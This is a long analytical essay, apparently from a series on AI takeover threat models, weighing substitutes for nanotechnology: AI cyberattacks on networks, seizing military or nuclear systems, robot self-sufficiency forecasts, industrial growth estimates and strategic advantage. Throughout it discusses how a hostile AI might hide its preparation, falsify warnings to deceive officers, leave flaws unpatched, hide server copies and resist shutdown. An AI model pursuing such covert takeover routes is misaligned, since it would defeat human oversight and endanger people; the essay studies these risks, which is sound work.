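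AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised it without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

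Twelve successes in twelve attempts are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the model's success rate on this network is above about 78%. How far the result extends to other networks depends on the test conditions:

- **AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.** The result therefore does not show what a member of the public could do with the released versions. This limit matters less for takeover, because safeguards that make a model refuse a user's request may not restrain a model acting on its own goals.
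- **Nobody was defending the network.** The models did not have to cope with a security team that might notice them and respond. In AISI's earlier ranges, models also paid no penalty for setting off alerts.
- **A setup error gave the models extra access at the start.** The test therefore says less about whether they could have got in from outside than about what they could do once inside.

Real products are harder targets. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra tasks on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% to 17% of the challenges in each of the first three categories and none of the Elite ones.

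According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, without anyone intending it. In most cases they used basic means, such as exposed login details. An AI does not need to match the best human hackers if enough organizations are careless.

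### Holding a network against its owners

Intruders can quickly lose access to a network, because its owners can disconnect machines, replace them or turn off the power. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes a test in which hackers from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gained initial access to a water facility and a government organization. The water facility quickly detected the intrusion, isolated it and stopped it from going further. The government organization received security alerts but failed to act on them.

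Owners also have the advantage of physical access to their equipment. When hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. A utility loses this option if it removes its manual controls or dismisses the staff who know how to use them.

An AI could compensate for losing networks by continually breaking into new ones. If defenders remove it from 1% of its networks each day, its chance of keeping any particular network for a year is under 3%. But if it also enters ten new networks a day, its total will level off at about 1,000, where it loses ten a day as well. These rates would probably not stay constant, however. Once one victim works out how the AI got in, others can look for the same signs and close the same gap, so the AI would lose many networks at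 once and find new ones harder to enter.

Most of those networks would also be of limited use for running the AI itself. Office computers cannot run a large model at a useful speed, so an AI would need specialized data centers to keep running, and their operators watch power consumption and customers' bills. The AI could still steal money and documents from the many companies whose computers could not run it.

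Disconnecting systems helps only if people know that they should, and it can be disruptive. Colonial Pipeline shut down its pipeline for several days after the 2021 attack, and the shutdown led to fuel shortages. A government would hesitate longer to disconnect a country's banks or hospitals, particularly if the evidence was ambiguous. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear consensus on which signs best warn of a loss of control, and no common framework for governments to analyze and respond to one. A five-hour attack could be over before officials agreed on what was happening.

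### Drones, command systems and nuclear weapons

An AI that controlled military equipment would have force as well as information, but in 2026 most of that equipment still needs people. The war in Ukraine has involved more drones than any earlier war, and human pilots have flown most of the attack drones by radio or through a thin optical fiber. Some drones carry software that follows a target the pilot has chosen, so they can finish the attack even if jamming cuts the radio link. A few older weapons are more autonomous. For decades, warships have carried guns that can automatically detect and shoot at incoming missiles once the crew switches them on.

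Command systems depend on AI more than the weapons do, mainly to sort information. The US military's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and other data, then marks possible targets for officers to review. NATO bought a version of it in 2025. Officers still decide whether to strike, but their review may be brief. The magazine +972 reported in 2024 that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli military disputed this account.

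An AI that compromised such a system could hide an attack or send soldiers against the wrong target. It could not make an army serve it for long, because commanders would soon call to question orders that made no sense. It could not use seized drones for long either, because small ones fly for less than an hour and need people to charge, arm and launch them. Existing military AI would therefore be more useful for disabling defenses than for holding territory.

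Governments keep nuclear weapons further out of reach. In the United States only the president can order their use. The order goes out as a coded message that crews must authenticate, and launching a missile takes more than one officer. Coded locks protect many warheads, and the most sensitive systems are separate from the public internet. Separation makes an attack much harder, although the Stuxnet malware damaged equipment at an isolated Iranian nuclear facility around 2010. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

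RAND considered three ways in which AI might lead to nuclear use. A government could make AI part of the decision process, an AI could deceive the people involved in it, or an AI could gain unauthorized control. Deception seems the most worrying, because locks and codes do not prevent a launch if the people who hold them believe a false warning. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An AI that falsified several sources at once would give such an officer less reason to doubt the warning. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* points out that RAND treated both deception and unauthorized control as serious risks, and dismissed them as extinction threats only because a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

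Starting a nuclear war would still be a poor way to take over, because it would wreck the industry and kill the workers that an AI depends on. An AI that no longer needed either would probably have easier options.

### Whether time favors the attacker

People who expect this kind of takeover to become possible over time can cite military competition. Jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot, which gives militaries a reason to build drones that don't need one, and a commander whose weapons wait for human approval may lose to one whose weapons do not. Civilian machines would add to what an AI could seize, and RAND warned that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. RAND has also built an exercise around an AI that controls robots, drones, and water and power systems, but such a scenario assumes this control and does not show how an AI would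 get it.

The evidence on networks is more mixed, because the tools that find flaws for attackers also find them for defenders. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). When that article appeared in early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later, the NCSC did report a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*), none of which exploited new weaknesses.

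This pattern suggests that software is improving faster than the organizations that use it. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An intruder can try a thousand things and needs only one to work, whereas a hospital that lets an AI rewrite its systems overnight risks stopping its own operations. Attackers' advantage may shrink as organizations replace old equipment and learn to patch within hours. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that the NCSC asked for this after the Zero Energy result. But I expect intrusion to get easier overall for the next few years.

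The argument that defenders will have the same tools as attackers is weaker for AI takeover than for ordinary cybercrime, because the tools may not be loyal. If the AI attempting a takeover is also the model that companies use to find and patch flaws, it can leave some unpatched. It may not even have to break in, because those companies have already given it access. Using several models from different developers would help, unless the models cooperated with one another.

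Some protections work even against hostile software, regardless of who has the better AI. Examples are a breaker that an engineer can close by hand, a separate telephone line between commanders, and a missile that needs two officers to launch it. RAND thought that existing best practices could mitigate the danger from hijacked robots if people applied them properly. But armies and companies have a reason to remove these protections, because each one costs money and takes time. Military automation may therefore eventually matter more to this path than further progress in hacking.

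## Whether robots could replace human workers

Hired workers, officials and soldiers could help an AI take control, but an AI that meant to kill everyone would first need machines to do their jobs. Ajeya Cotra proposed a test for "self-sufficient AI" in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, by asking whether the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

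To pass, the AIs would have to grow in number as well as keep the power on and repair what broke. They could fit some extra copies of themselves onto existing chips by making their software more efficient, but further growth would require them to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Eventually they would also have to replace materials that ran out and survive rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

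The test depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI clever enough to run a power plant through robots still fails the test if the robots don't exist and people run all the plants. Cotra expects the delay between AI having the ability and passing the test to last no more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers would automate their own work as soon as they could.

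If a critic proved that robots cannot replace human workers before 2075, that would be a good argument against everyone dying and the AI surviving before then. Loss of control would still be about as likely because, as Cotra accepts, AIs might rule while people still did key physical jobs.

### Cotra and Lee's forecasts

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. In 2026 she debated this in Asterisk with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and has long reported on self-driving cars. Lee gave less than a 10% chance that such a population would exist within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

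Cotra's forecast covers two routes to AI self-sufficiency. In one, ordinary robots gradually take over the physical work. In the other, superintelligent systems direct laboratory research that produces tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. She finds it hard to give the second route a very low probability. Someone who shares her other views but rejects nanotechnology should therefore expect self-sufficiency later than she does, though she did not say how she divides her probability between the routes. Lee agreed that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but thought developing the new kind of technology might take decades.

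Both agree that the humanoid robots companies already make are not yet very useful. Lee blames the robots' bodies as much as their software. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can move in many directions, and picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a hand feels, so software has no data from which to learn human dexterity. She also gave the usual reply, that robot hands might combine several cruder senses, just as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for their cameras' weaknesses.

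Cotra suspects that the software is the bigger problem, and the history of remote control supports her. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people have handled radioactive material through mechanical arms since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. If a person can do a job through a machine that cannot do it alone, the machine's body is good enough for that job. However, these are only the jobs that somebody found worth doing remotely, and they may have been slow or expensive. Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned equipment to suit them, for example with bigger knobs. The limits of robot hands therefore seem to be the weakest of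 his reasons.

Lee's evidence on reliability is better. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour, were delivering lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee thinks this didn't require a major breakthrough, and he suspects that repairs, human upkeep and thin profits held the robots back. Self-driving cars also took far longer than he expected to get from handling 99% of situations correctly to nearly all of them.

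Lee contrasted the human body, which can work for decades, with a robot prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. How much this matters depends on who does the repairs. If ten million robots each broke down once a week and each repair took a person two hours, the repairs would occupy 500,000 people working 40 hours a week. If each robot broke down once a year, fewer than 10,000 people would be enough. If robots could repair one another, weekly breakdowns would take up only about 1% of their working time, plus spare parts.

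Chip factories are Lee's main example of knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

Cotra answered that companies will train AI on this knowledge while the experts are still there, because it is profitable. She added that a sufficiently capable AI could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubted that the profits would be so large, because he assumed that factories had already automated most routine tasks and kept people mainly to fix problems. Cotra replied that the profits would come from building more factories, since AI companies want more chips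 than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make. Collier added that American efforts to make chips domestically are short of trained staff.

In her first answer, Cotra assumes years of human cooperation before any attack. Her second could work after the experts were dead, but it would be slow, because an advanced chip takes about three months to manufacture. An AI could run many trials at once, but it would still wait months for the results of each round.

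Lee also stressed that the remaining human jobs are widely scattered. People climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl through narrow spaces to connect them. If the AIs need something from a mine in Chile, and robots can do 99% of the work there, somebody still has to be on site for the other 1%. The number of people required depends more on the number of places than on the amount of work. For example, if a supply chain had 20,000 such places and each needed one person on duty day and night, filling the shifts would take about 100,000 people.

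Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn these odd jobs together, much as language models learned programming, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from broad training data. Lee expects businesses to keep buying cheaper, specialized machines and paying a person to load and repair them. If he is right, automation could go very far without bringing AI close to self-sufficiency. He would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, as a sign that he was wrong. Cotra would forecast a later date for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years.

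### How many people an AI would still need

Full self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and Cotra thinks weaker ones may matter more for policy. She guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She would like to know when that number will fall to a million, 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000, because once it reaches the thousands, a small group of coerced people or defectors could keep a hostile AI running.

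Each milestone would make a different kind of takeover possible. An AI that depended on a million workers would have to rule something like a small country. One that needed only 10,000 might manage with the staff of one large company. If it needed only 1,000, it might find that many people willing to help it knowingly, though they would have to be in the right places and either have the right skills or be able to follow instructions.

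Lee thinks instructions could replace many of the skills workers need. He imagines people wearing cameras and earpieces through which an AI tells them exactly what to do, and expects this to become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. He doubts that people would put up with it. He also rejects the idea that a thousand such people would be enough, and guesses that it would take tens of millions. Cotra imagines millions of robots with a few thousand people filling the gaps, but Lee thinks there are too many gaps in too many places.

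Neither of them had a detailed count. Cotra proposed mapping every stage of AI production to find out what people and robots each do at TSMC, in power stations and elsewhere. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she defined a first threshold, "adequacy", as the point where machines can produce anything at all in a sector without people. No major sector has reached it. Modern farms have tractors and combine harvesters, but they would still harvest nothing without human labor. She thinks AI research is close to the threshold and will cross it well before AI production does. She forecasts that automated research will then produce AIs that learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need.

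### Doubling time and the number of robots

The time it takes to get from a few useful robots to enough of them depends mostly on the doubling time, which is how long a growing stock takes to double. A stock that starts at N and doubles every d months will have reached this size after t months:

N × 2^(t/d)

Ten doublings multiply a stock by 1,024, so 10,000 useful robots today would become about 10 million. That would take ten years at one doubling a year, but ten months at one a month. The starting number matters much less than the doubling time, since starting with 1,000 robots instead of 10,000 would add only a little over three doublings.

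The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Other counts differ by a factor of two. The table shows estimates for the first half of the year from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026), and Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

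| Who counted | Robots shipped, January to June 2026 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | World |
| Counterpoint | More than 22,000 | World |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | World |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | More than 30,000 | Chinese makers |
| Chinese industry body headed by Zhang Feng | More than 40,000 | China |

These counts are tiny compared with the more than four million industrial robots, mostly fixed arms, already working in factories, but shipments are growing fast. Counterpoint's figure for the first half of 2026 was nearly four times that of a year earlier, a doubling about every six months. IDC's 432% increase implies a doubling about every five months.

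These figures are for deliveries, and nobody knows how many of the robots do work that an employer would otherwise pay a person to do. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains* (Yu, 2026) reported that industrial use was increasing, but Liao described robots working on trial factory lines. The industry tracker HumanoidMegaHub attributed most of the growth in the third quarter to theme parks, shops and public venues. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 robots by September, and *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (Global Times, 2026) shows one of its robots giving a tea ceremony demonstration at a theme park. The number of robots doing work that a person would otherwise be paid to do could easily be below the 10,000 in the example.

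People assemble today's robots from parts that other people made, so the current doubling time reflects how much companies are investing, starting from a very low base, rather than robots copying themselves. But people could keep building robots in large numbers for quite a while. The parts resemble those of cars, and the car industry makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year. If somebody designed a humanoid robot worth buying by the million, factories could probably supply it without any robot labor.

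Lee's own figures imply rapid growth once a capable robot exists. He estimated that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with human abilities to at least 100 million affordable, easily repaired robots. Starting from a first batch of 1,000, the number of robots would have to double every 7 to 14 months. Lee and Cotra therefore disagree mainly about when a good enough robot will exist.

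### The case for faster growth

People who expect an "industrial explosion" think that robots will eventually build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power plants that robots need. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought described three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the robot economy doubles about once a year with existing physical technology. Finally, nanotechnology shortens the doubling time to days or weeks. If nanotechnology were impossible, only the third stage would disappear. Part of the argument for that stage is that living things can multiply very quickly. Fruit fly populations, for example, can double in days. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence, since it shows only that some physical things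 can grow that fast.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimated the second stage from official statistics. His method is easiest to see in an economy with a single product. Suppose that making the product uses up a share a of output, that replacing worn-out equipment takes a share w, and that each unit of yearly output requires k units of equipment. If all the remaining output becomes new equipment, the economy's growth rate is:

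g = (1 − a − w) / k

With invented values of 0.5 for a, 0.05 for w and 0.65 for k, g is about 0.69 a year, and the economy doubles every year. Binder made the equivalent calculation for 402 American industries at once, using 2017 government tables of what each industry buys from the others. He found that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly once a year, or in well under two years if he allowed for construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

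The result is so much faster than ordinary growth because today's economy has a limited number of workers. A country that doubled its factories would have nobody to staff the new ones, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also make robot workers, nearly all their output could go into expansion.

Binder assumes AI that can do any work a person can do, including controlling machines, at a competitive price, though he assumes no new science. He calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labor at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. That is 1,000 hours of work, so the robot would have to run day and night, match a person's output every hour and cost almost nothing to maintain. At 40 useful hours a week, it would need about six months. That would still be a very good investment, but weekly breakdowns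 could eliminate much of the return.

Binder expects the first doubling of the whole economy to take several years, longer than later doublings, because few automated factories exist and the machine tools to build more are scarce. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

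### A solar grid that doubles in weeks

In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder then considered what better technology could do for the energy supply. He started with the energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce as much energy as was used to make it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. An economy that runs on such panels cannot grow faster than the panels can generate the energy needed to make new ones.

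Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive decades outdoors. Binder designed one to last one year. It is a thin plastic film containing two layers of perovskite, a material that absorbs light very well, and robots would unroll it across the ground and staple it down. Iron-air batteries would store power for the night. Including a 1,000-kilometer transmission line, the system would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. After he included the energy and delays involved in building the factories, the system's fastest possible doubling time was about 16 days. Across all the designs he considered, the doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month, even with 12 days of transport delay at every link in the supply chain.

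The design assumes abundant robot labor and some unproven parts. Manufacturers do not yet make these perovskite cells on a large scale, and researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, but it would have to last a year. Known reserves of iodine and cesium would run short after a few doublings of the world's power supply, although Binder thinks seawater could provide iodine and a different cell could work without cesium.

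A power grid that could double in weeks would not make the rest of the economy double that fast. The economy in Binder's model doubles in about seven months, assuming 2017 production methods, factories running at emergency rates and no equipment that exists only to serve human workers. Making energy free shortens this only to between five and six months, because the industries that make machine tools and steel then limit growth. Robots and chips have long supply chains and might be slower still, but Binder found them harder to estimate from basic physics.

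Nanotechnology would face some of the same limits. Binder notes that any system that stores power overnight and sends it across a country has to build batteries and conductors, which would keep its doubling time in the range of weeks. Only a system that did everything locally might double its energy supply within several days. A well-designed robot economy could therefore come closer to nanotechnology's speed than a comparison with bacteria suggests, if somebody had already built the robots.

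### Replies to the growth estimates

An earlier version of Binder's first installment, *AI Industrial Takeoff*, acknowledged that most economists expect much less from AI, predicting a few percentage points of extra growth at best. Part of the gap comes from different assumptions, since an estimate for AI that helps with some tasks does not apply to AI that does all of them. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thought Binder's analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but very little about how likely it was. That is fair, because the tables show how fast machines could multiply if they could do every job, but not when they will be able to.

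Jones and Tonetti (2026) object more specifically, in *Past Automation and Future AI*, that "weak links" limit the growth explosion. In their model, doing more of one task does little to make up for doing too little of another, so the tasks machines do badly hold back output even if machines do the rest extremely well. For example, a factory with perfect robots would still stop if its furnace broke and nobody could repair it.

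Binder replies that workers who lose their old jobs can move into the tasks that machines cannot do. If people still have to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran out of workers, and by then engineers would probably have automated the last tasks. This is a strong argument about growth, but it gives much less support to claims about self-sufficiency. At the end of that growth, every worker would be doing something essential that no machine could do, so an AI could control an enormous robot economy and still be unable to survive without people.

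Materials might also run out. Commenters on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that no plausible oil supply could support an economy ten times larger, and that four hours of battery storage could not make solar power reliable. One reply was that coal and gas can be turned into liquid fuel. Binder himself expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold. If the economy switched to solar, batteries and nuclear power at present costs, it would take closer to two years than one to double.

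Most of this growth would have to happen in the open. Lee, in a comment on his newsletter Understanding AI, asked how an AI with a trillion dollars and a million virtual workers could build an army. A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, local officials would want to meet the chief executive, and skilled employees would work out what they were making. On a remote island, the AI would first have to spend years building ports and airports. But it would not have to hide factories that made products people wanted, and Binder thinks governments would find it very hard to forbid such factories, because any country that allowed them would soon be far richer than its rivals.

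### Rebuilding after a collapse

An AI might not need a robot economy before people died if it could build one afterwards from what they left behind. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended this possibility in an online exchange. He imagined that everyone on Earth had died, leaving one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI ran on a chip attached to a solar panel and controlled two robots. The robots would salvage more chips and panels to run more copies of the AI, and would build more robots from scrap. Houses and data centers contain hundreds of millions of usable chips, panels can last for 30 years, and one robot could repair another.

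His critic thought that such machines would stop working within weeks or months, because they depend on an industrial civilization that relies on trade, and that power grids would fail within days. Unless AIs had already automated the economy, the critic expected that they would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could sustain robot production, since easily accessible resources would be scarcer and the AIs would have very little computing power.

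Part of this disagreement was a misunderstanding, because the critic had assumed that the AI drew its power from the grid. Once Byrnes pointed out that the AI had its own solar panels, the critic agreed that it could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly. The estimate of centuries therefore does not address the scenario Byrnes described.

How much computing power the AI needs still matters. Byrnes assumed that one chip or less would be enough for the equivalent of one person. A leading AI chip draws about 700 watts, while a 400-watt solar panel averages perhaps 70 watts over day and night, so running one chip continuously would take about ten panels and a battery. Today's largest models need at least eight such chips, and so 80 panels or more. The world has billions of panels, so the AI would not run out, but its two robots would have to move and connect dozens of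 them before it could make its first copy.

Salvage would also give the AI only a limited time to learn to make new chips. If 10% of the surviving chips failed each year, half would be gone in under seven years and about 96% after 30. Byrnes answered that a minimal chip industry could be much simpler than ours, which companies have designed to keep costs low. An AI could draw very fine circuits with electron beams, using machines far easier to build than today's best lithography equipment. The method is extremely slow, so the AI would need huge buildings full of these machines. That might be possible within a few decades, but the robots would also have to learn to make the vacuum pumps, precise motors and very pure materials that each machine requires.

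If Byrnes is right, an AI could kill everyone well before it met Cotra's full definition of self-sufficiency. But his example starts with no humans alive, and RAND's researchers found it very hard to see how an AI could reach the last few thousand people. Survivors who knew what had happened could smash solar panels and robots far more easily than the AI could replace them, at least in the early years.

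## How much speed and decisiveness is lost

Robots, hired workers and captured governments might eventually give an AI much of what nanotechnology was supposed to give it, but assembling them would take longer and give people more chances to interfere. How much safer this makes people depends on which part of a takeover slows down. A slow attack gives everyone time to fight back, but a long preparation helps only if somebody notices it and objects.

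### Preparation, speed and decisiveness

The speed of a takeover is measured by the time from the AI's first hostile act until its control becomes irreversible. A hostile act openly opposes human control, such as disabling an army or refusing to shut down. Everything earlier counts as preparation, including thefts that nobody connects with an AI. Decisiveness is the chance that people cannot stop an attempt once it has started.

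Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a phase of covert preparation, the AI works out a plan and may hide its intentions so that its programmers do not switch it off. Once it is strong enough not to need secrecy, it moves to overt implementation.

In Yudkowsky's version the second phase lasts about a second. The AI hides its hostility while it raises its chance of success from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9999%, and strikes when the extra certainty no longer justifies waiting. People would notice nothing before they died, even though the AI might have spent the equivalent of millions of years of its own thinking time preparing.

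If most objections to the nanotechnology scenario are right, an AI would need longer to prepare, but its attack would be just as fast. An AI that needed ten years of laboratory experiments to develop its machines could still release them all at once. The same is true of some substitutes for nanotechnology, as in AI 2027, where robots take years to build but the biological attack is over quickly. On these paths, an AI mainly loses the ability to finish preparing before anyone can find out.

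Suppose people have a 2% chance each month of discovering a plan early enough to stop it. A plan that takes one month to prepare escapes discovery 98% of the time, a one-year plan 78%, and a five-year plan only 30%. If the monthly chance is 0.1%, however, the five-year plan escapes 94% of the time. These rates are invented, but they show why it isn't enough for a critic to establish that a path is slow. The critic also has to argue that people would recognize the preparation for what it was, and in time to act, since discovering a plan a week before the attack is of little use if the response takes a month.

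### Two grades of advantage

Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination." *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that how big a lead is needed depends on the opposition. A technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than threatening destruction, because the ruler might have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

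Sotala thought that focusing on domination left out too much, because an AI could wreck civilization and perish with it without ever dominating. He therefore defined a major strategic advantage as one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where a catastrophe does serious damage around the world and kills at least ten million people. Such a disaster could also weaken institutions and make a later takeover by another AI easier.

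Without nanotechnology, an AI might have only a major advantage instead of a decisive one. That would lower the risk of takeover but would not make the AI safe. A major advantage can still be enough for takeover if nobody resists. Sotala puts his scenario of gradual delegation to AI systems in the major-advantage category.

Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, proposed a more practical test. Under this test, an actor has a decisive advantage if it can keep developing its own technology while stopping everyone else from developing anything stronger, and would plausibly be willing to do so. It therefore has to overcome retaliation. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that suffers a first strike can still hit back at something the attacker values. An attacker could escape deterrence by killing the leaders who would order the response, destroying their weapons, or becoming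 able to survive the response.

An AI might not care how many people died in a counterattack, but it would care about its computers. As long as it runs in a few large data centers with human staff, people can threaten something it needs. Nanotechnology was supposed to remove that threat. An AI with only stolen weapons or hired workers could do enormous damage, but people could still deter it.

A side with a lead may also choose not to use it. For several years after 1945, the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had no practical way to strike back. Pimpale recounts that some senior officers wanted a preventive war, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise, and President Eisenhower recoiled from the number of dead. This is weak reassurance about AI, because the argument that AI might take over already assumes an AI willing to attack.

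### Comparing the paths

Where anyone has offered a figure, the times in the table come from the sources in the third column. The remaining columns are judgments about how each path would work.

| Path | Preparation time | Basis for the time | Visibility | Dependence on people | If the attempt fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology designed by computation | Weeks | Estimate in the 2023 LessWrong post on robotic infrastructure | Very low until the attack | One brief job for people who don't know its purpose | A bad batch may pass unnoticed, so the AI can try again |
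| Nanotechnology developed by experiment | At least 30 years | Estimate in *Contra EY* | Moderate, because of laboratories and failed prototypes | Skilled staff for years | People can close the laboratories |
| Robots built in one captured country | 1 year, or more than 6 | The 2023 post's estimate, or one doubling a year from 1% of the world economy | High | High until robots replace the workers | Other countries can bomb the factories |
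| Robots that people want and pay for | 2 to 3 years | Scenario in AI 2027 | Open factories, hidden intentions | Falls as robots multiply | People can shut the AI down, at a growing economic cost |
| Hired labor and existing institutions | Probably years | Rough judgment, no published figure | Low at first, high once the AI arms itself | High throughout | Police seize servers, but hidden copies may survive |
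| Existing weapons and computer networks | Hours for one company network, unknown for a country | AISI's test for the first figure | High once the AI uses them | High, for electricity, repairs and launch crews | Owners disconnect machines and close the gap |
| Gradual delegation to AI | Years or decades | Rough judgment, no published figure | Open throughout | Falls slowly | There is no single attempt, and people can take functions back while they still know how |

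The preparation times differ by a factor of several hundred, as do the two figures for nanotechnology alone. Much of the speed that would be lost if nanotechnology were impossible is therefore lost anyway if developing it requires experiments. Someone who accepts the 30-year estimate should think an AI would prefer robots to nanotechnology, since robots would be quicker.

Failure also has different consequences on different paths. Karnofsky accepts on Cold Takes that if people discovered an AI's plans early, they could drastically reduce its numbers by attacking the few places that held most of its servers. He thinks AIs could protect themselves by spreading over several sites, some underground and some on hardware used without its owners' knowledge. The survivors would have to start again with fewer resources, in a more suspicious world. A failed nanotechnology experiment would alert no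 one if it looked like an ordinary laboratory mistake.

Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which still work when everybody knows about them, from covert ones, which become useless once exposed. Nuclear weapons are public and can win concessions without being fired. A secret swarm of drones is covert, because a government that found out about it would seize it. Covert capabilities tend to do more harm, since their owner gains from them only by using them. A robot economy could be a public capability once it was large enough, but until then it would have to be either hidden from people or accepted by them. Nanotechnology could stay covert until it was used, and no substitute in the table offers both that secrecy and independence from people.

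### Starting with a tenth of the resources

The effect of slower growth is easiest to see when an AI starts out weaker than its opponents. Suppose that a group (an AI, with or without human allies) controls one-tenth of the resources its rivals have. If the group's resources double every d days and the rivals stand still, it catches up after:

t = d × log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 × d

The group needs 23 days at one doubling a week, more than three years at one doubling a year, and just under two years at the seven-month doubling time that Binder calculated for an automated economy. Starting with a hundredth of the rivals' resources would only double these times.

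Rivals would probably not stand still. If their resources double every D days, the time becomes:

t = log₂(10) / (1/d − 1/D)

Suppose a group starts at a tenth of its rivals' size. If it doubles weekly while they double yearly, it catches up in about 24 days, and the rivals' growth barely delays it. If it doubles yearly while they double every two years, it needs 6.6 years. If both double at the same rate, it never catches up. A slower path therefore gives the rivals more time and more to gain from copying the technology. Copying is also easier if the technology is robots, which everyone can buy, than if it is nanomachines that only the AI would understand.

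Matching everyone else's resources is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that past coups succeeded with a few battalions, as long as the rest of the army stayed out. An AI inside a government could likewise win long before it reached parity. A group that did reach parity would still have to win a war. The example of matching resources applies best to an AI that has to overpower its opponents from outside.

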